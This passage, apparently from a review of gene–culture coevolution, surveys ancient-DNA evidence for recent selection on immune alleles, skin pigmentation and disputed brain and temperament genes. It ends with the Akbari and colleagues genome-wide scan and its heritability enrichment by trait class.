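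Malaria left its mark mostly outside Europe, but ancient DNA is most plentiful in Europe and the Near East. Six of the histories that Akbari and colleagues reconstructed there involve immunity or have prompted proposals about infection:

| Gene | What the allele does today | Change in frequency | Period | Estimated *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HLA-DQB1* | Raises the risk of coeliac disease | About 0 to 20% | Last 4,000 years | 4.4% |
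| *HLA-DRB1* | Raises the risk of multiple sclerosis | About 0 to 16%, then a decline | 6,000 to 2,000 years ago, then since | 4.2%, then −2.1% |
| *ABO* | Produces blood group B | About 0 to 10% | Last 6,000 years | 2.7% |
| *TYK2* | Linked to tuberculosis in people with two copies | About 0 to 9%, then down to 3% | 9,000 to 3,000 years ago, then since | 2.3%, then −1.9% |
| *HFE* | Can cause iron overload in people with two copies | About 1% to 5%, then down to 4% | 5,000 to 2,000 years ago, then since | 2.7%, then −1.3% (not significant alone) |
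| *CCR5* | Protects people with two copies from HIV-1 | About 2% to 8% | 6,000 to 2,000 years ago | 1.2% |

The formula behind these estimates counts time in units of two generations, so the values of *s* correspond to the advantage of having two copies of an allele. One copy gives about half as much. For *HLA-DQB1*, the advantage is about 2.2% per copy, enough to raise an allele's frequency from just over 1% to 20% in 4,000 years.

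The HLA genes encode proteins that display fragments of microbes on the surface of cells, where immune cells can recognise them. Different versions display different fragments, so a version that works well against one disease may work badly against another. People with two copies of the *HLA-DQB1* allele, for example, are 19 times as likely to develop coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten in wheat and some other cereals, yet it became common among people whose ancestors had eaten wheat for thousands of years. Its benefit must have outweighed this harm, and was most likely protection against some infection. Because the allele became common so long after farming began, Akbari and colleagues conclude that the infections responsible were not only, or even largely, a product of early agriculture. Later changes such as larger towns could have contributed, but no one has identified the microbe.

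Researchers have proposed several causes for the rise of the *CCR5* allele Δ32. HIV can't be the cause, because it began to spread among people only in the twentieth century. An early study dated the rise to the Middle Ages and suggested that the allele had protected people from the Black Death. Akbari and colleagues found that most of the rise came more than 2,000 years ago, far too early for that epidemic. Earlier plague outbreaks remain a possible cause, because the bacterium was present in western Eurasia for about 5,000 years. Other diseases are also possible causes.

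*TYK2* is the best-studied case of a reversal. Kerner, Laval and colleagues (2021), in *Human ancient DNA analyses reveal the high burden of tuberculosis in Europeans*, traced the allele through 1,013 ancient genomes. It stayed below 3% until about 5,000 years ago, reached nearly 10% about 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to 2.9%. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis spread within the last 6,000 years, as farming communities grew, so the team first tested whether selection against the allele began with farming. In their simulations, an allele selected against that early couldn't have become as common as this one did by the Bronze Age, so they ruled out a start that early.

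In the best model, selection began about 1,900 years ago and reduced the reproduction of people with two copies of the allele by about 20%. That would have lowered the allele's frequency from 9% to about 4% today, close to its actual frequency. But the estimates are imprecise. Selection could have begun between 500 and 7,900 years ago, and the reduction in reproduction could have been between 6% and 82%.

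Akbari and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to selection and suggest that a different disease may have been common then. Kerner and colleagues think that migration and drift are enough to explain it, since more than 20% of comparable variants rose at least as much over the same period. Akbari and colleagues have a larger dataset and correct better for ancestry, which favours their explanation, but they don't identify a disease that the allele protected people against.

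Even the link with tuberculosis is disputed. Cardona (2026), in *Rethinking TYK2 P1104A*, argues that the allele mainly weakens an inflammatory signal that can damage the lungs, while largely preserving the immune response that controls the bacteria. He also cites a study of 116,732 people in the UK Biobank, in which the 249 people with two copies were no more likely to need hospital treatment for infections of this kind. That is weak evidence, because few people in modern Britain are exposed to the bacteria. The original study found only 11 people with two copies, but seven had tuberculosis, and Kerner and colleagues cite a later British study that also found an excess of people with two copies among tuberculosis patients. Tuberculosis is still the best candidate to explain the allele's decline, though the evidence is weaker than the rise and fall in its frequency suggests.

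### Where selection favoured a risk allele for multiple sclerosis

Multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, is most common in northern Europe. The *HLA-DRB1* allele in the table is its strongest known genetic risk factor, and one copy roughly triples the risk. Researchers agree that selection made the allele common but disagree about where.

Barrie and colleagues compared about 410,000 British volunteers with 318 ancient people to trace each part of the volunteers' genomes to an ancient population. DNA from the herders of the steppe north of the Black Sea carried the highest risk at nearly all the relevant positions in the HLA region. In ancient genomes, the allele first appears in an Italian farmer who lived more than 7,700 years ago, but it became common only about 5,300 years ago, as the Yamnaya herding culture emerged on the steppe. The team concluded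 that selection raised the risk among these herders, that their migration carried it into Europe about 5,000 years ago, and that selection continued there. Northern Europeans have more steppe ancestry, which would help explain why more of them have the disease.

Akbari and colleagues confirm that selection favoured the allele, but they found that this selection began south of the Caucasus, in people without steppe ancestry. They attribute most of the difference between northern and southern Europe to selection after the migration. For the period before 3,500 years ago, they estimate a selection coefficient of 11.1% in northern Europe and 6.1% in the southwest, with standard errors of 2.5 and 2.1 points. The 5-point gap is about 1.5 times its own standard error, so these estimates alone are not strong evidence that selection differed between the regions. The evidence for an earlier start outside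 the steppe challenges Barrie and colleagues more directly.

Where selection began affects which cultural practice could have been responsible. If it began among the Yamnaya, their life with large herds is an obvious candidate. If it began elsewhere and was strongest in Europe after the Yamnaya arrived, crowding, migration or a new disease could have mattered more. Either way, the increased risk of multiple sclerosis was a side effect, since the disease gave nobody an advantage.

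Barrie and colleagues searched the medical literature for a benefit that could explain why selection favoured these alleles. In their main analysis, 11 of the 14 favoured alleles had reported links to protection from infections. They warn that many of these links may be unreliable, because studies of infectious disease are often small and tend to focus on genes that researchers already suspected. They also found that genetic risk for rheumatoid arthritis, another immune disease, was highest among hunter-gatherers and then fell, yet many of the alleles involved had links to the same infections. Since the same infections are linked to both a rise in risk for one disease and a fall in risk for the other, these links don't explain much about either change.

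### Inferring a cause from timing

For most of these immune alleles, the case for a cultural cause rests largely on the allele having changed in frequency while people were also living more densely, keeping more animals or moving more widely. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on blood and immune traits was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming, as this explanation predicts. But so many things changed in the Bronze Age that we can't tell from timing alone which of them mattered.

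Estimated dates can also change. Kerner and colleagues found that the *HFE* allele peaked at a frequency of nearly 10% in the Middle Ages and estimated that selection against it began about 700 years ago. Using many more genomes, Akbari and colleagues estimate that it peaked at about 5% roughly 2,000 years ago. Some researchers had proposed that the allele protected people from plague, but Akbari and colleagues consider this unlikely because, by their dating, it was already declining by the time of the great plagues of the sixth and fourteenth centuries.

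Akbari and colleagues found no evidence that selection changed the frequency of the main cystic fibrosis allele while cholera was probably common. Two copies of the allele are lethal without treatment, so geneticists had proposed that one copy protected people from cholera, much as one sickle-cell copy protects them from malaria. Selection could still have held the allele at a steady frequency, because the method used detects only consistent trends.

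A better test would compare each allele with local evidence of crowding, livestock or the disease itself. Evershed and colleagues made this kind of comparison for milk, and the explanation based on how much milk people used failed. Explanations based on livestock might fail too. DNA from microbes in ancient skeletons can show that a disease was present, but it survives poorly, so not finding it is only weak evidence that the disease was absent.

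### Lighter skin

Skin colour shows some of the clearest evidence of recent selection of any human trait. In the same ancient genomes, Akbari and colleagues found strong evidence of selection for alleles that lighten the skin at nine places in the genome and probable evidence at a tenth. They found no evidence of selection for alleles that darken it. The genes involved include *SLC45A2* and *TYR*, which affect the production of melanin, the skin's main pigment. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for light skin rose by 1.8 standard deviations, measured by the variation among people today.

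*SLC45A2* alone accounts for 52% of that rise, and the ten places in the genome that contribute most account for 75%. Two results suggest that selection acted on skin colour itself, or on something closely tied to it, rather than raising the score only as a side effect of favouring *SLC45A2* for an unrelated reason. The trend remains detectable until the 79 places that contribute most are left out, and the data fit a model in which selection acted on each allele in proportion to its effect on pigmentation.

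The leading explanation for lighter skin in regions with weak sunlight is vitamin D, which the body needs to absorb calcium. Skin makes vitamin D when exposed to ultraviolet light, but melanin blocks some of that light, so dark skin makes less under a weak sun. Severe deficiency causes rickets, which softens children's bones and can deform a girl's pelvis enough to make childbirth dangerous later. Under the strong tropical sun, dark skin protects people from sun damage and can still make enough vitamin D.

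On this account, latitude alone could explain the selection. Another explanation adds diet, a cultural cause. Fish and some other animal foods contain vitamin D, while cereals contain almost none. Hunter-gatherers in northern Europe could have eaten enough vitamin D to get through the dark months, but farmers who lived mainly on grain would have depended more on making it in their skin. Akbari and colleagues favour this explanation, but their study doesn't test it against evidence of what people ate.

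The main argument that diet contributed to lighter skin is timing. People had lived in Europe for more than 30,000 years before farming arrived. An allele with an advantage of only 0.5% per copy would rise in frequency from 1% to 50% in about 26,000 years. If weak sunlight had been enough to favour lighter skin, the alleles for it should have had time to become common among the hunter-gatherers, yet much of the change came in the last 10,000 years.

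One good reply is that selection can't spread an allele a population doesn't have, and some of these alleles may have been missing or extremely rare among Europe's hunter-gatherers. Another is that many ancestors of living Europeans had not spent those 30,000 years in Europe. Europe's first farmers came from Anatolia, where the sun is stronger, so moving north would have exposed them to new selection even if their diet had stayed the same.

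Other genetic evidence fits a shortage of vitamin D, but it doesn't show whether cereals, weak sunlight or both caused the shortage. Akbari and colleagues found selection for an allele near *DHCR7* that raises vitamin D levels without lightening the skin. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* describes a 2022 study by Mathieson and Terhorst, who compared ancient and living people in Britain. They found signs of selection at seven places in the genome over the past 4,500 years, most of them linked to vitamin D or calcium. Of the 28 traits they tested with polygenic methods, only skin pigmentation showed evidence of selection.

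To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare people at similar latitudes who ate different amounts of fish. If the diet explanation is right, selection for lighter skin should have been weaker in coastal groups that kept fishing than in inland farmers. Chemical traces in bones can show how much seafood each group ate. Supporters of the diet explanation often point to the Inuit, who have darker skin than their latitude would suggest and a traditional diet rich in vitamin D. But the ancestors of the Inuit reached the Arctic fairly recently, so selection may have had too little time to act.

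Even if diet played no part in this selection, clothing and fire did, because they let people live that far north, and clothing also keeps the sun off the skin. This makes culture a condition for the selection, which is a weaker claim than saying a change in diet caused it. The evidence for selection is about as strong for lighter skin as for lactase persistence. The case that farming drove the selection for lighter skin is weaker, closer to the case for plant fats, because the comparison that could test it is still missing.

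## Single genes once claimed for brain size, language and temperament

Geneticists have looked for recent selection on the brain. Their lists of selected genes from the 2000s include many that are active in the nervous system. A few of these became famous as genes for brain size, speech or a taste for adventure, but none has held up as a case of genetic change driven by culture.

### What the early lists contained

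OpenEvo's five classes of genes come from *How culture shaped the human genome*, a 2010 review by Kevin Laland, John Odling-Smee and Sean Myles. The review's main table lists genes with signs of recent selection and gives a likely cultural cause for each class. Counting each name once per class, it contains:

| Class | Entries | Proposed cultural cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity and resistance to disease | 31 | Migration, farming, crowding |
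| Nervous system, brain development, language | 28 | Complex thought, social intelligence, use of language |
| Digestion and metabolism of food and alcohol | 21 | Dairying, diet, drinking |
| Skin, hair and eyes | 21 | Migration, choice of mates |
| Energy use, tolerance of heat and cold | 16 | Migration into new climates |
| Breakdown of plant toxins | 4 | Domestication of plants |
| Skeleton | 4 | Migration, choice of mates |
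| Jaw muscle and tooth enamel | 2 | Cooking, diet |

The nervous-system class contains more than a fifth of the entries and is larger than the food class. Laland (2008) had already concluded that a substantial share of the genes recently favoured by selection are active in the brain.

The evidence for these 28 genes was weak. Most were identified by scanning the genome for selective sweeps, which can provide evidence of selection but not show what a variant does or whether culture caused the selection. Genes active in the brain are often active in other organs too, and two of the 28 encode smell receptors. The 2010 review warned that such lists contain an unknown number of false positives, and that in the vast majority of cases nobody had shown that a cultural practice caused the selection.

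The review also lists mathematical models of motives, in which culture changes the frequency of genes for cooperation, aggression, jealousy or faithfulness, but those genes were hypothetical. The table of real genes has no class for motives. The closest candidate in it is *SLC6A4*, the serotonin transporter gene, which researchers had linked to anxiety.

### *ASPM* and microcephalin

Some mutations that disable *ASPM* or microcephalin (*MCPH1*) cause microcephaly, in which the brain is far smaller than normal. In 2005 Bruce Lahn's group at the University of Chicago published two papers on common variants of these genes that cause no disease. Bower reports in *Genes tied to recent brain evolution* that the group examined DNA from 1,186 adults in 59 populations. The researchers estimated that one microcephalin variant arose about 37,000 years ago and one *ASPM* variant about 5,800 years ago.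 Both seemed too common to have spread by chance in that time, so the researchers concluded that selection had spread them.

The dates of the two variants encouraged cultural explanations. *No evidence that polymorphisms of brain regulator genes Microcephalin and ASPM are associated with general mental ability, head circumference or altruism* notes that the *Microcephalin* date roughly matches the spread of symbolic behaviour in Europe, and the *ASPM* date roughly matches the rise of cities in the Near East. But the margin of error for the *ASPM* date runs from 14,100 to 500 years ago, so the variant could have arisen before farming or at the end of the Middle Ages.

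The variants were also more common in some populations, such as Europeans, than in others. Lahn put this down to chance in UChicago Medicine's *University of Chicago researchers find human brain still evolving*, which announced the results. He said the favoured variants of the next two brain-size genes might be more common in Asians or Africans. The papers still drew accusations of racism. In The Scientist's *Brain genes changing*, the biologist Morris Goodman called the idea that selection had acted on brain size "all speculation".

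Later studies looked for an effect on the brain and didn't find one. Roger Woods and colleagues scanned the brains of 120 people and found that the variants did not account for differences in volume (summary reproduced in Khan, *Genes & brain size*). Another team, in one of the few early studies to test a motive, found no link to mental ability, head size or altruism. Lahn's group reached a similar conclusion about test scores in *The ongoing adaptive evolution of ASPM and Microcephalin is not explained by increased intelligence* (Mekel-Bobrov, Posthuma and colleagues, 2007). Woods and colleagues suggested in Science News' *Evolving genes may not size up brain* that if selection did favour the variants, it may have been because they affected the reproductive organs or other tissue outside the brain.

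These results mean that nobody has evidence for the effect on brain size that made the two genes famous, though they don't rule out a small effect. A study of 120 people has a good chance of detecting a variant only if it accounts for at least about 6% of the variation in brain volume, which would be a very large share for a single common variant.

The evidence for selection weakened too. The original *ASPM* study compared the gene with computer simulations of human history. *Comment on "Ongoing Adaptive Evolution of ASPM"* (Yu, Hill and colleagues, 2007) compared it with other human genes instead and found that its pattern of variation was not unusual. According to the review *Autosomal recessive primary microcephaly (MCPH)*, population growth and geographic spread could have produced the patterns in both genes without selection.

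However, the later paper *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation and from a De Novo Mutation* estimates a 0.87 probability that selection favoured an *ASPM* variant. It estimates that the variant is about 97,000 years old and began to spread about 17,000 years ago (range 800 to 56,000). Even if selection did occur, these dates are too uncertain to connect it to a cultural practice.

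### Tone languages and the opposite direction of cause

*ASPM* may still have a connection with culture, but one in which the gene influences language. In tone languages such as Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable can change the meaning of a word. In 2007 Dan Dediu and a colleague noticed that these languages tended to be less common where the newer versions of *ASPM* and microcephalin were common. They proposed that the versions slightly affect how people hear or learn pitch, and that this small bias adds up as each generation learns the language from the last.

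*Tone and genes* (Dediu 2021) repeated the test with 175 samples from 129 populations, allowing for language family and for contact between neighbours. A weak link between tone and *ASPM* remained. The link with microcephalin largely reflected differences between Africa and the rest of the world, and Dediu now thinks it was probably a false positive.

Dediu also describes an experiment with 426 Cantonese speakers. Of the 22 variants tested, only the *ASPM* one was associated with how well people perceived tones, and the effect was in the predicted direction. This is better evidence than a map, because it compares people within one population. But the variant would have changed a cultural practice by affecting an ability, without that practice having selected for the variant. Dediu thinks the variant probably spread through migration and drift.

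### *FOXP2* and speech

The best-known claim about language began with a family in which 15 people over three generations had trouble making the rapid, coordinated movements of speech and other problems producing and understanding language. All of them had a mutation in one copy of *FOXP2*, a gene that controls the activity of other genes.

Enard and colleagues (2002) compared the *FOXP2* protein across species. Only one of its building blocks had changed in the roughly 130 million years of evolution separating mice from the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, leaving aside two repetitive stretches. Two more had changed in the human line since then. To find out whether selection had been recent, the researchers read about 14,000 DNA letters near these changes in 20 people and calculated a statistic called Tajima's *D*:

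$$D = \frac{\pi - S/a_1}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\pi - S/a_1)}}, \qquad a_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{i}$$

Here *n* is the number of copies of the DNA in the sample, *π* is the average number of differences between two copies, and *S* is the number of positions at which any copies differ. *D* should be near zero in a population of constant size without selection. After a sweep, nearly everyone has the same stretch of DNA, and few people carry each new mutation on it. Each mutation adds to *S* but hardly changes *π*, so *D* becomes negative.

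Tajima's D, a statistic used to detect selection, was −2.20 for *FOXP2*, and only one of 313 other genes had a lower value. Enard and colleagues estimated that the favoured version became universal within the past 200,000 years, and suggested that better speech could have helped modern humans to expand. If so, the use of language could have favoured genetic variants that improved speech.

Ancient DNA soon contradicted the date. Fisher (2019), in *Human genetics*, explains that Neanderthals had the same two changes, which therefore probably date back at least 400,000 years, to our common ancestors. Selection might still have acted on something else in the gene, but Atkinson, Audesse and colleagues (2018), in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations*, found a fault in the original test for selection.

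Seven of the 20 people in the 2002 sample were from Africa. People outside Africa descend largely from a small group that left the continent, so their DNA is relatively uniform. Adding a few Africans to such a sample brings in many new variable positions, which raises *S* but has less effect on *π*, so *D* falls even without a sweep. When Atkinson and colleagues pooled 53 genomes in about the original proportions, *FOXP2* had a *D* of −1.31, among the lowest 5% of values in the genome. In Africans alone it was −0.57 and in everyone else −0.66, both within the normal range.

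Enard and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a mixed sample was very unlikely to distort a second statistic, which measures an excess of new alleles at high frequency. That statistic had also pointed to a sweep, but it was no longer significant in the larger dataset. In the non-Africans of another large dataset, *D* for the three stretches studied in 2002 was among the lowest 5%, but it was normal in the non-Africans of the first large dataset, so this is weak evidence of a sweep.

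Much older selection remains possible. Atkinson and colleagues tested for it by comparing human and chimpanzee variation, but the result was inconclusive (*p* = 0.68). Selection that old would have acted on the ancestors of all living humans, so it could not be a recent response to a particular way of life.

Common variants of FOXP2 also don't seem to explain why some people are better with language than others. *Common Genetic Variants in FOXP2 Are Not Associated with Individual Differences in Language Development* tested 13 variants in 812 people and found no association, though a sample of that size could easily miss a variant that explained much less than 1% of the differences. Fisher points out that the gene still matters, because damage to one copy severely disrupts speech.

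Other language genes could have been under recent selection. *The evolutionary history of genes involved in spoken and written language* reports selective sweeps in a group of ten genes associated with language impairment and dyslexia, all after modern humans separated from Neanderthals. But a sweep alone does not show that the variants spread because they improved language.

### *DRD4* and migration

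Claims about temperament bear more directly on motivation. The gene *DRD4* encodes a receptor for dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. One stretch of the gene is repeated, and the number of repeats varies from person to person. In 1996 two teams reported that people with longer versions, especially the one with seven repeats, scored higher on novelty seeking.

Chen, Burton and colleagues (1999), in *Population Migration and the Variation of Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Allele Frequencies Around the Globe*, compared 39 populations. Long versions of the gene were more common in populations whose ancestors had travelled farther, and more common in nomadic groups than in settled ones. One explanation is that curious people had more surviving children in unfamiliar places. Another is that restless people were more likely to leave, which would move the allele without giving anyone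 a reproductive advantage. The second explanation would count as gene–culture coevolution only in the broad sense.

Chance could also produce the pattern. As people spread from Africa across Asia and into the Americas, small groups repeatedly split off to found new populations, each carrying only some of the previous population's alleles. Many alleles with no effect on behaviour therefore become steadily more or less common along the route. Matthews and Butler (2011) used neutral DNA to account for this, and concluded that drift and mixing alone could not explain the correlation between migration distance from Africa and how common the two-repeat and seven-repeat versions of *DRD4* are.

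That supports the hypothesis, but the rest of the case is weak. A 2008 meta-analysis by Munafò and colleagues found no reliable association between the repeats and novelty seeking or similar traits. Geneticists also disagree about whether the seven-repeat version was under recent selection. Ding and colleagues reported evidence for it in 2002, but Naka and colleagues found no sign of strong recent selection in 2011. An unusual distribution of the allele would still need an explanation, but without a reliable effect on temperament, there is little reason to think novelty seeking explains it.

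### The serotonin transporter and collectivism

The claim about *SLC6A4* links the gene to a cultural value. A stretch of DNA beside the gene comes in a short and a long version. The short version reduces production of the protein that clears serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Several early studies linked the short version to anxiety, and to depression after stressful events.

In *Culture–gene coevolution of individualism–collectivism and the serotonin transporter gene*, Chiao and Blizinsky (2010) compared 29 countries and found that the short version of the gene was more common in countries with more collectivist values, which put the group ahead of the individual. They proposed that close-knit communities protect carriers from stress, so collectivist values and the short version could have spread together. This would also explain why countries with more carriers did not report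 more anxiety and depression.

The 29 countries are not independent tests of this idea. The short version makes up about 70% to 80% of copies in East Asia and about 40% to 45% in Europe, and East Asian countries also tend to score higher on collectivism. Any allele that happens to differ between the two regions could show a similar correlation. Eisenberg and Hayes made this objection in a 2011 reply, arguing that the original analysis had not allowed for the populations' shared history.

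### Why the claims failed

Comparisons between populations are easy to misread because neighbouring and related populations share both genes and customs. Among 29 independent countries, a correlation of 0.37 is statistically significant by the usual test. If 29 countries share so much history that they provide only as much information as five independent ones, the threshold rises to 0.88. Dediu's method partly addresses this problem. The 2007 study controlled for history and contact, and compared the correlation between tone and the two genes with the correlations between many other genetic variants and language features. This comparison showed how often a correlation that strong arises by chance.

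Small samples also made studies within populations unreliable. In a candidate-gene study, researchers choose a gene because its function seems relevant and test whether its variants are associated with a trait. If a variant accounts for 0.02% of the differences between people in a trait, a study needs about 39,000 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it, even at the usual significance threshold for a single test. Many early studies had a few hundred. With samples that small, most associations that reach significance are likely to be flukes or large overestimates, and journals are more likely to publish them than results that show no association.

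In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses for Major Depression Across Multiple Large Samples*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 of the most studied candidate genes for depression, including *SLC6A4*, in samples of up to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more strongly associated with depression than genes chosen at random. They also found no good evidence that the best-known variants made people more vulnerable to stress. The study didn't test collectivism, but it removed the main support for the mechanism Chiao and Blizinsky had proposed.

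Claims about *ASPM*, microcephalin and *FOXP2* also relied on a mistaken inference from disease to normal variation. *Genes, Cognition, and Communication*, a review of genes and developmental disorders, presents microcephalin and *ASPM* as a cautionary tale about this inference. A mutation that disables a gene can show that the brain needs that gene, but not that ordinary differences in the gene make some people's brains larger or their speech more fluent.

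These tests support no single-gene case for culture-driven change in human cognition or temperament, but they don't show that selection had no effect on behaviour. The tests for sweeps that failed to support *ASPM* and *FOXP2* also missed recent selection on amylase, and they are poorly suited to detecting selection spread over hundreds of alleles. The studies of brain size and test scores could have missed small effects because they had too few people, which is also why candidate-gene studies so often reported false effects.

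## What a genome-wide scan of ancient DNA shows for each class of trait

Studies of famous genes can't compare classes of traits fairly, because researchers choose those genes for their suspected effects. In a genome-wide scan, geneticists look for selection at every variant they can read and only then check which traits the selected variants affect. If culture changed digestion and immunity but not the mind, variants that affect the mind should be no more common among the selected variants than elsewhere in the genome.

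The scan by Akbari and colleagues is the largest of its kind and the most direct test so far of the contrast between bodily and mental traits. The variants with the strongest evidence of selection matter a great deal for blood and immunity but hardly at all for psychiatric traits. This seems to conflict with another of the scan's results, that polygenic scores for several psychiatric and cognitive traits changed substantially over the same period.

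### How the scan separates selection from ancestry

The team combined DNA from 15,836 ancient people, who lived over the past 18,000 years, with DNA from 6,438 living people. All had West Eurasian ancestry, meaning ancestry from Europe and the Near East. The team produced new data for 10,016 of the ancient people. David Reich, whose laboratory led the work, says in the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* that the team's paper alone doubles the size of the ancient human DNA literature.

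Ancient DNA is full of gaps. Nearby DNA letters tend to be inherited together, so the team used complete genomes from living people to predict the missing letters. They then discarded variants that seemed unreliable, which left 9.7 million to test.

The main difficulty was distinguishing selection from migration, which can also change an allele's frequency. Earlier scans often treated each later population as a mixture of earlier ones and looked for alleles whose frequencies did not fit the mixture. This method works best with DNA from the true source populations, which geneticists rarely have. Akbari and colleagues instead measured the genetic similarity between every pair of people in the sample. For each variant, they then tested whether the date when people lived and their genetic similarity together predicted the allele's frequency better than similarity alone.

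Under constant selection, the logarithm of an allele's odds changes in a straight line over time. The model is therefore

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + s\,t + g.$$

Here *p* is the allele's frequency in the population a person belonged to, *t* is when the person lived, *s* is the selection coefficient and *α* is a constant. The term *g* represents ancestry and drift. Its value can differ from person to person, but people with similar ancestry tend to have similar ones.

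Suppose an allele was rare among hunter-gatherers and common among the farmers who replaced them. Its frequency would jump when the farmers arrived, but *g* could account for the jump, because the farmers differed from the hunter-gatherers across the whole genome. If the allele then kept spreading for thousands of years among people of similar ancestry, a positive *s* would explain the rise much better than *g* would.

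The model assumes that selection was equally strong at all times and places, so it can miss an allele that was useful only briefly or in one region. The researchers give the *TYK2* allele, which became more common and then rarer, as a possible example. This is a serious limitation for a study of cultural effects. Le, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe*, had warned that cultural change might cause short bursts of selection, which a test across all of prehistory could overlook, so they examined several periods separately. If a marriage custom affected reproduction for a thousand years in one part of Europe, the newer scan would probably not detect it.

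### How the researchers set the threshold

For each variant, the team divided the estimate of *s* by its standard error to get *Z*, which measures how far the estimate is from zero. Geneticists usually require a *Z* of at least 5.45 in a genome-wide scan. But the values in this scan were too large overall, with a median *Z*² 4.75 times what chance alone should produce.

The usual correction assumes that most of the genome is not under selection and shrinks every *Z* until the typical variant looks neutral. Here that would have raised the threshold to a *Z* of about 11.9. Akbari and colleagues argue that the assumption is wrong for these data, because selection on one allele also changes the frequency of nearby alleles, and most of the genome lies near an allele that shows evidence of selection.

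They instead set the threshold using trait associations in living people. About 1.3 million variants are associated with at least one of 452 traits in the UK Biobank. Selection acts only on alleles that have an effect, so selected variants should be associated with traits more often than random ones. Raising the threshold removes false positives, so the share of remaining variants with a known association should increase, then level off once few false positives are left.

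The share levelled off at a *Z* of 8.23, at about 5.2 times the rate for random variants. The researchers used this *Z* as their threshold and divided every *Z* by 1.51 to put it on the conventional scale. They estimate that a variant above the threshold has a more than 99% chance of reflecting real selection on itself or a nearby variant.

Harmful mutations keep arising in the most functionally important parts of the genome. One possible objection is that when selection removes them, it also removes some of the DNA nearby, which could disturb the frequencies of harmless variants there. When the team corrected for this process, the share levelled off at about 2.4 times the random rate instead of 5.2, but at the same *Z*. The researchers also simulated European history 800 times with sustained selection for particular alleles and 800 times without it, and the pattern appeared only in the simulations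 with that selection. These are good checks, but simulations can rule out only the errors that researchers think to include.

### 479 places in the genome

With this threshold, the team found evidence of selection at 479 places in the genome, or loci, including 410 outside the HLA region of immune genes. With a looser threshold, at which they expected half of the results to be false, they found 7,689 loci outside that region, which implies more than 3,800 real cases of selection.

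Even so, the researchers attribute only about 2% of the variation in allele frequencies over time to sustained selection in one direction. That is compatible with Simon and Coop's conclusion that migration and drift caused nearly all the genetic change in Europe over the past 5,000 years. The total variation is so large that 2% of it is enough to involve thousands of loci.

Earlier scans found far fewer loci. The first large one, in 2015, reported 12, and *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* reported 21 in 2024. A 2024 preprint by Akbari's team, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise*, already reported 347 loci from 8,433 ancient people. Nearly doubling that sample therefore explains only a small part of the increase since the earlier scans. The new method, including its new way of setting the threshold, probably explains much more.

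Akbari and colleagues also rechecked 38 loci outside the HLA region that had reached significance in at least one of five earlier scans. Only 18 passed their threshold. Most of the other 20 seem to have been false positives caused by the mixing of populations with different allele frequencies, even though the earlier researchers had also tried to correct for ancestry. Of the 410 loci, 392 had not reached significance in any of the five earlier scans, so the evidence for most of them comes from one team's method.

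*Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) is a partly independent check by another group. They studied 7,244 people from five regions of the world, using the conventional correction, which makes the typical variant look neutral. They found evidence of selection at 24 loci in Europe, four in East Asia and three in the Americas. They found none in South Asia or Africa, where they were less likely to detect it.

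Colbran and colleagues report that scans of Europe rank loci in a similar order, and that the counts of 24 and 410 differ mainly because of the threshold. Their scan had only about a 50% chance of detecting an allele with a 2% advantage per copy in Europe. The median advantage in the larger scan, by Akbari's team, was about 0.43% per copy, so the smaller scan would have missed most of those loci even if all of them were real. The strongest cases have good independent support, but whether the weaker ones count depends on how Akbari's team set its threshold.

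### Which traits the selected variants affect

To compare classes of traits, Akbari and colleagues calculated heritability enrichment. A trait's heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences. The enrichment for a set of variants is

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{\text{share of the trait's heritability that the variants explain}}{\text{share of all variants that belong to the set}}.$$

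If 1% of all variants show strong evidence of selection and they explain 5% of a trait's heritability, the enrichment is 5. If they explain 1%, the enrichment is 1, which means they explain no more than the same number of other variants would. The calculation adjusts for 97 other properties of variants, such as how common they are and whether they lie in a gene's coding region.

The team did this for 107 traits and averaged the results within each class. In the last column, a *Z* above 1.96 is significant by the usual standard for a single test:

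| Class | Traits | Enrichment (95% interval) | *Z* for stronger selection in the Bronze Age than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood, immune and inflammatory | 20 | 5.68 (3.12–8.24) | 3.96 |
| Biomarkers | 9 | 5.21 (3.17–7.26) | 3.07 |
| Cardiometabolic | 20 | 2.07 (1.27–2.87) | 3.58 |
| Life history and reproduction | 7 | 1.89 (0.92–2.86) | 2.54 |
| Other | 25 | 1.86 (1.23–2.49) | 2.83 |
| Behavioural | 13 | 1.23 (0.99–1.46) | 1.96 |
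| Mental, psychiatric and nervous | 13 | 0.99 (0.90–1.08) | −0.61 |

The enrichment is clearly above 1 for blood and immune traits, biomarkers (laboratory measurements of substances in the body), cardiometabolic traits and the mixed class of other traits. These results support the view that selection in the past 10,000 years acted strongly on the body's response to infection and, less strongly, on how it processes food.

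The result for life history and reproduction is uncertain. The class contains only seven traits, and the data are compatible with anything from no enrichment to more than the estimate for cardiometabolic traits. This is unfortunate because these traits are the most closely related to reproduction.

The estimate for behavioural traits is also uncertain, but its interval is much narrower. The interval only just includes 1, so a small enrichment is quite possible, but its upper end is 1.46, less than half the lowest plausible value for immune traits. If we treat the estimates as independent, the gap between immune and behavioural traits is about 3.4 times its standard error, which is strong evidence that selected variants matter more for immunity than for behaviour. The gap between cardiometabolic and behavioural traits is only about twice its standard error, so the evidence that selected variants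 matter more for metabolism than for behaviour is borderline.

The psychiatric class has the most precise result, and it shows no enrichment. Its interval runs from 0.90 to 1.08, so selected variants probably explain at most about 8% more of these traits' heritability than expected from their number. The behavioural class has the same number of traits, so a small sample of traits can't explain this result.

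A trait with an enrichment of 1 may still have been under selection, because the calculation includes only variants that each show strong evidence of selection.

### Stronger selection in the Bronze Age

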